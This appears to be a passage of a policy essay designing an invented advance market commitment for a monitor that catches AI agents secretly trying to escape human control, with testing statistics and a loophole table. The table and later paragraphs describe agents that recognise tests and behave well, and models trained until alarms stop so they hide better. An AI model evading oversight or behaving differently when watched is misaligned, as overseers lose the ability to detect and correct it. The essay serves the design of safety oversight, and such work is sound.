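Suppose, as an invented example, that funders offer a $200 million advance market commitment for a monitor that watches *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks on their own, while they write software. It must catch an agent that secretly tries to escape human control. The NSF required applicants to state a precise safety property, the conditions under which it holds and a plan for testing it. A first draft along those lines might be:

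1. **Purpose:** the monitor alerts a human reviewer before an agent completes any action meant to evade oversight.
2. **Conditions:** it works on agents from at least three developers, including one model released after the monitor was submitted.
3. **Detection:** it catches at least 99% of the attempts in a secret set of staged cases.
4. **False alarms:** it raises at most one per 1,000 ordinary tasks.
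5. **Rare failures:** testers can be 95% confident that it misses an attempt in fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary tasks.
6. **Cost:** it adds no more than 5% to the cost of running the agent.
7. **Access:** the winner licenses it to every developer at a capped price.
8. **Judging:** an independent committee runs the tests, and no funder or applicant has a seat on it.

The fifth requirement alone would take an enormous amount of testing. If the monitor missed an attempt in exactly one in 100,000 tasks, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* tasks would be (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 300,000 tasks. The committee would have to examine that many tasks closely and find no missed attempt, or 30 million tasks for a limit of one in 10 million. One of the Canadian projects Brooks describes is adapting statistical tools for rare events to AI models, which might reduce these numbers.

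A developer could meet several of these requirements with a monitor that does not do its job.

| Requirement | How a developer could meet it and miss the aim | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Catch 99% of staged attempts | Tune the monitor to the tricks that test writers usually choose | Pay a rival team for every new trick that gets past it |
| One false alarm per 1,000 tasks | Produce so many false alarms that reviewers ignore the real ones | Count only the attempts that reviewers actually stop |
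| No misses in 300,000 tasks | Submit agents that can tell they are in a test and behave well | Sample tasks from real customers' work, with their consent |
| Work on a later model | Train the later model until the alarms stop, which may teach it to hide better | Forbid training on the alarms, and inspect the training records |

A monitor that meets the false-alarm requirement could still raise mostly false alarms if real attempts are rare. If agents make 10 real attempts in a million tasks, for example, the monitor would catch nearly all of them but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. A reviewer who has dismissed 99 false alarms may well dismiss the real one too.

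Training against the monitor would be the hardest loophole to close, because the committee could not detect it without access to the developer's records. Making buyers pay part of the price, the usual safeguard in an advance market commitment, would not help much either, because the buyers would be AI companies. They may prefer a monitor that rarely interrupts their customers, and other people could suffer much of the harm from an attempt it missed.

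The specification would also have to change as models improved, because a fixed test could be out of date within a year. The pneumococcal rule against stricter requirements would therefore not suit AI agents. But if funders could tighten the test freely, they could avoid ever paying. As one compromise, funders could fix in advance how new tests will be written and split the $200 million into five yearly payments of $40 million, each conditional on passing that year's tests.

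AI companies might both fund such a commitment and be the most likely to win it, whereas no vaccine company contributed to the pneumococcal fund. Funders could avoid some of these problems by starting with a smaller commitment for a method of estimating how often a model fails. Researchers would build test models that fail at rates known only to the committee, such as once in 50,000 tasks, and funders would pay for a method that estimates those rates accurately. Because the committee would know the right answers, a developer could not win just by making the alarms stop. The method would not catch real attempts, but funders would need something like it before they could judge a monitor.
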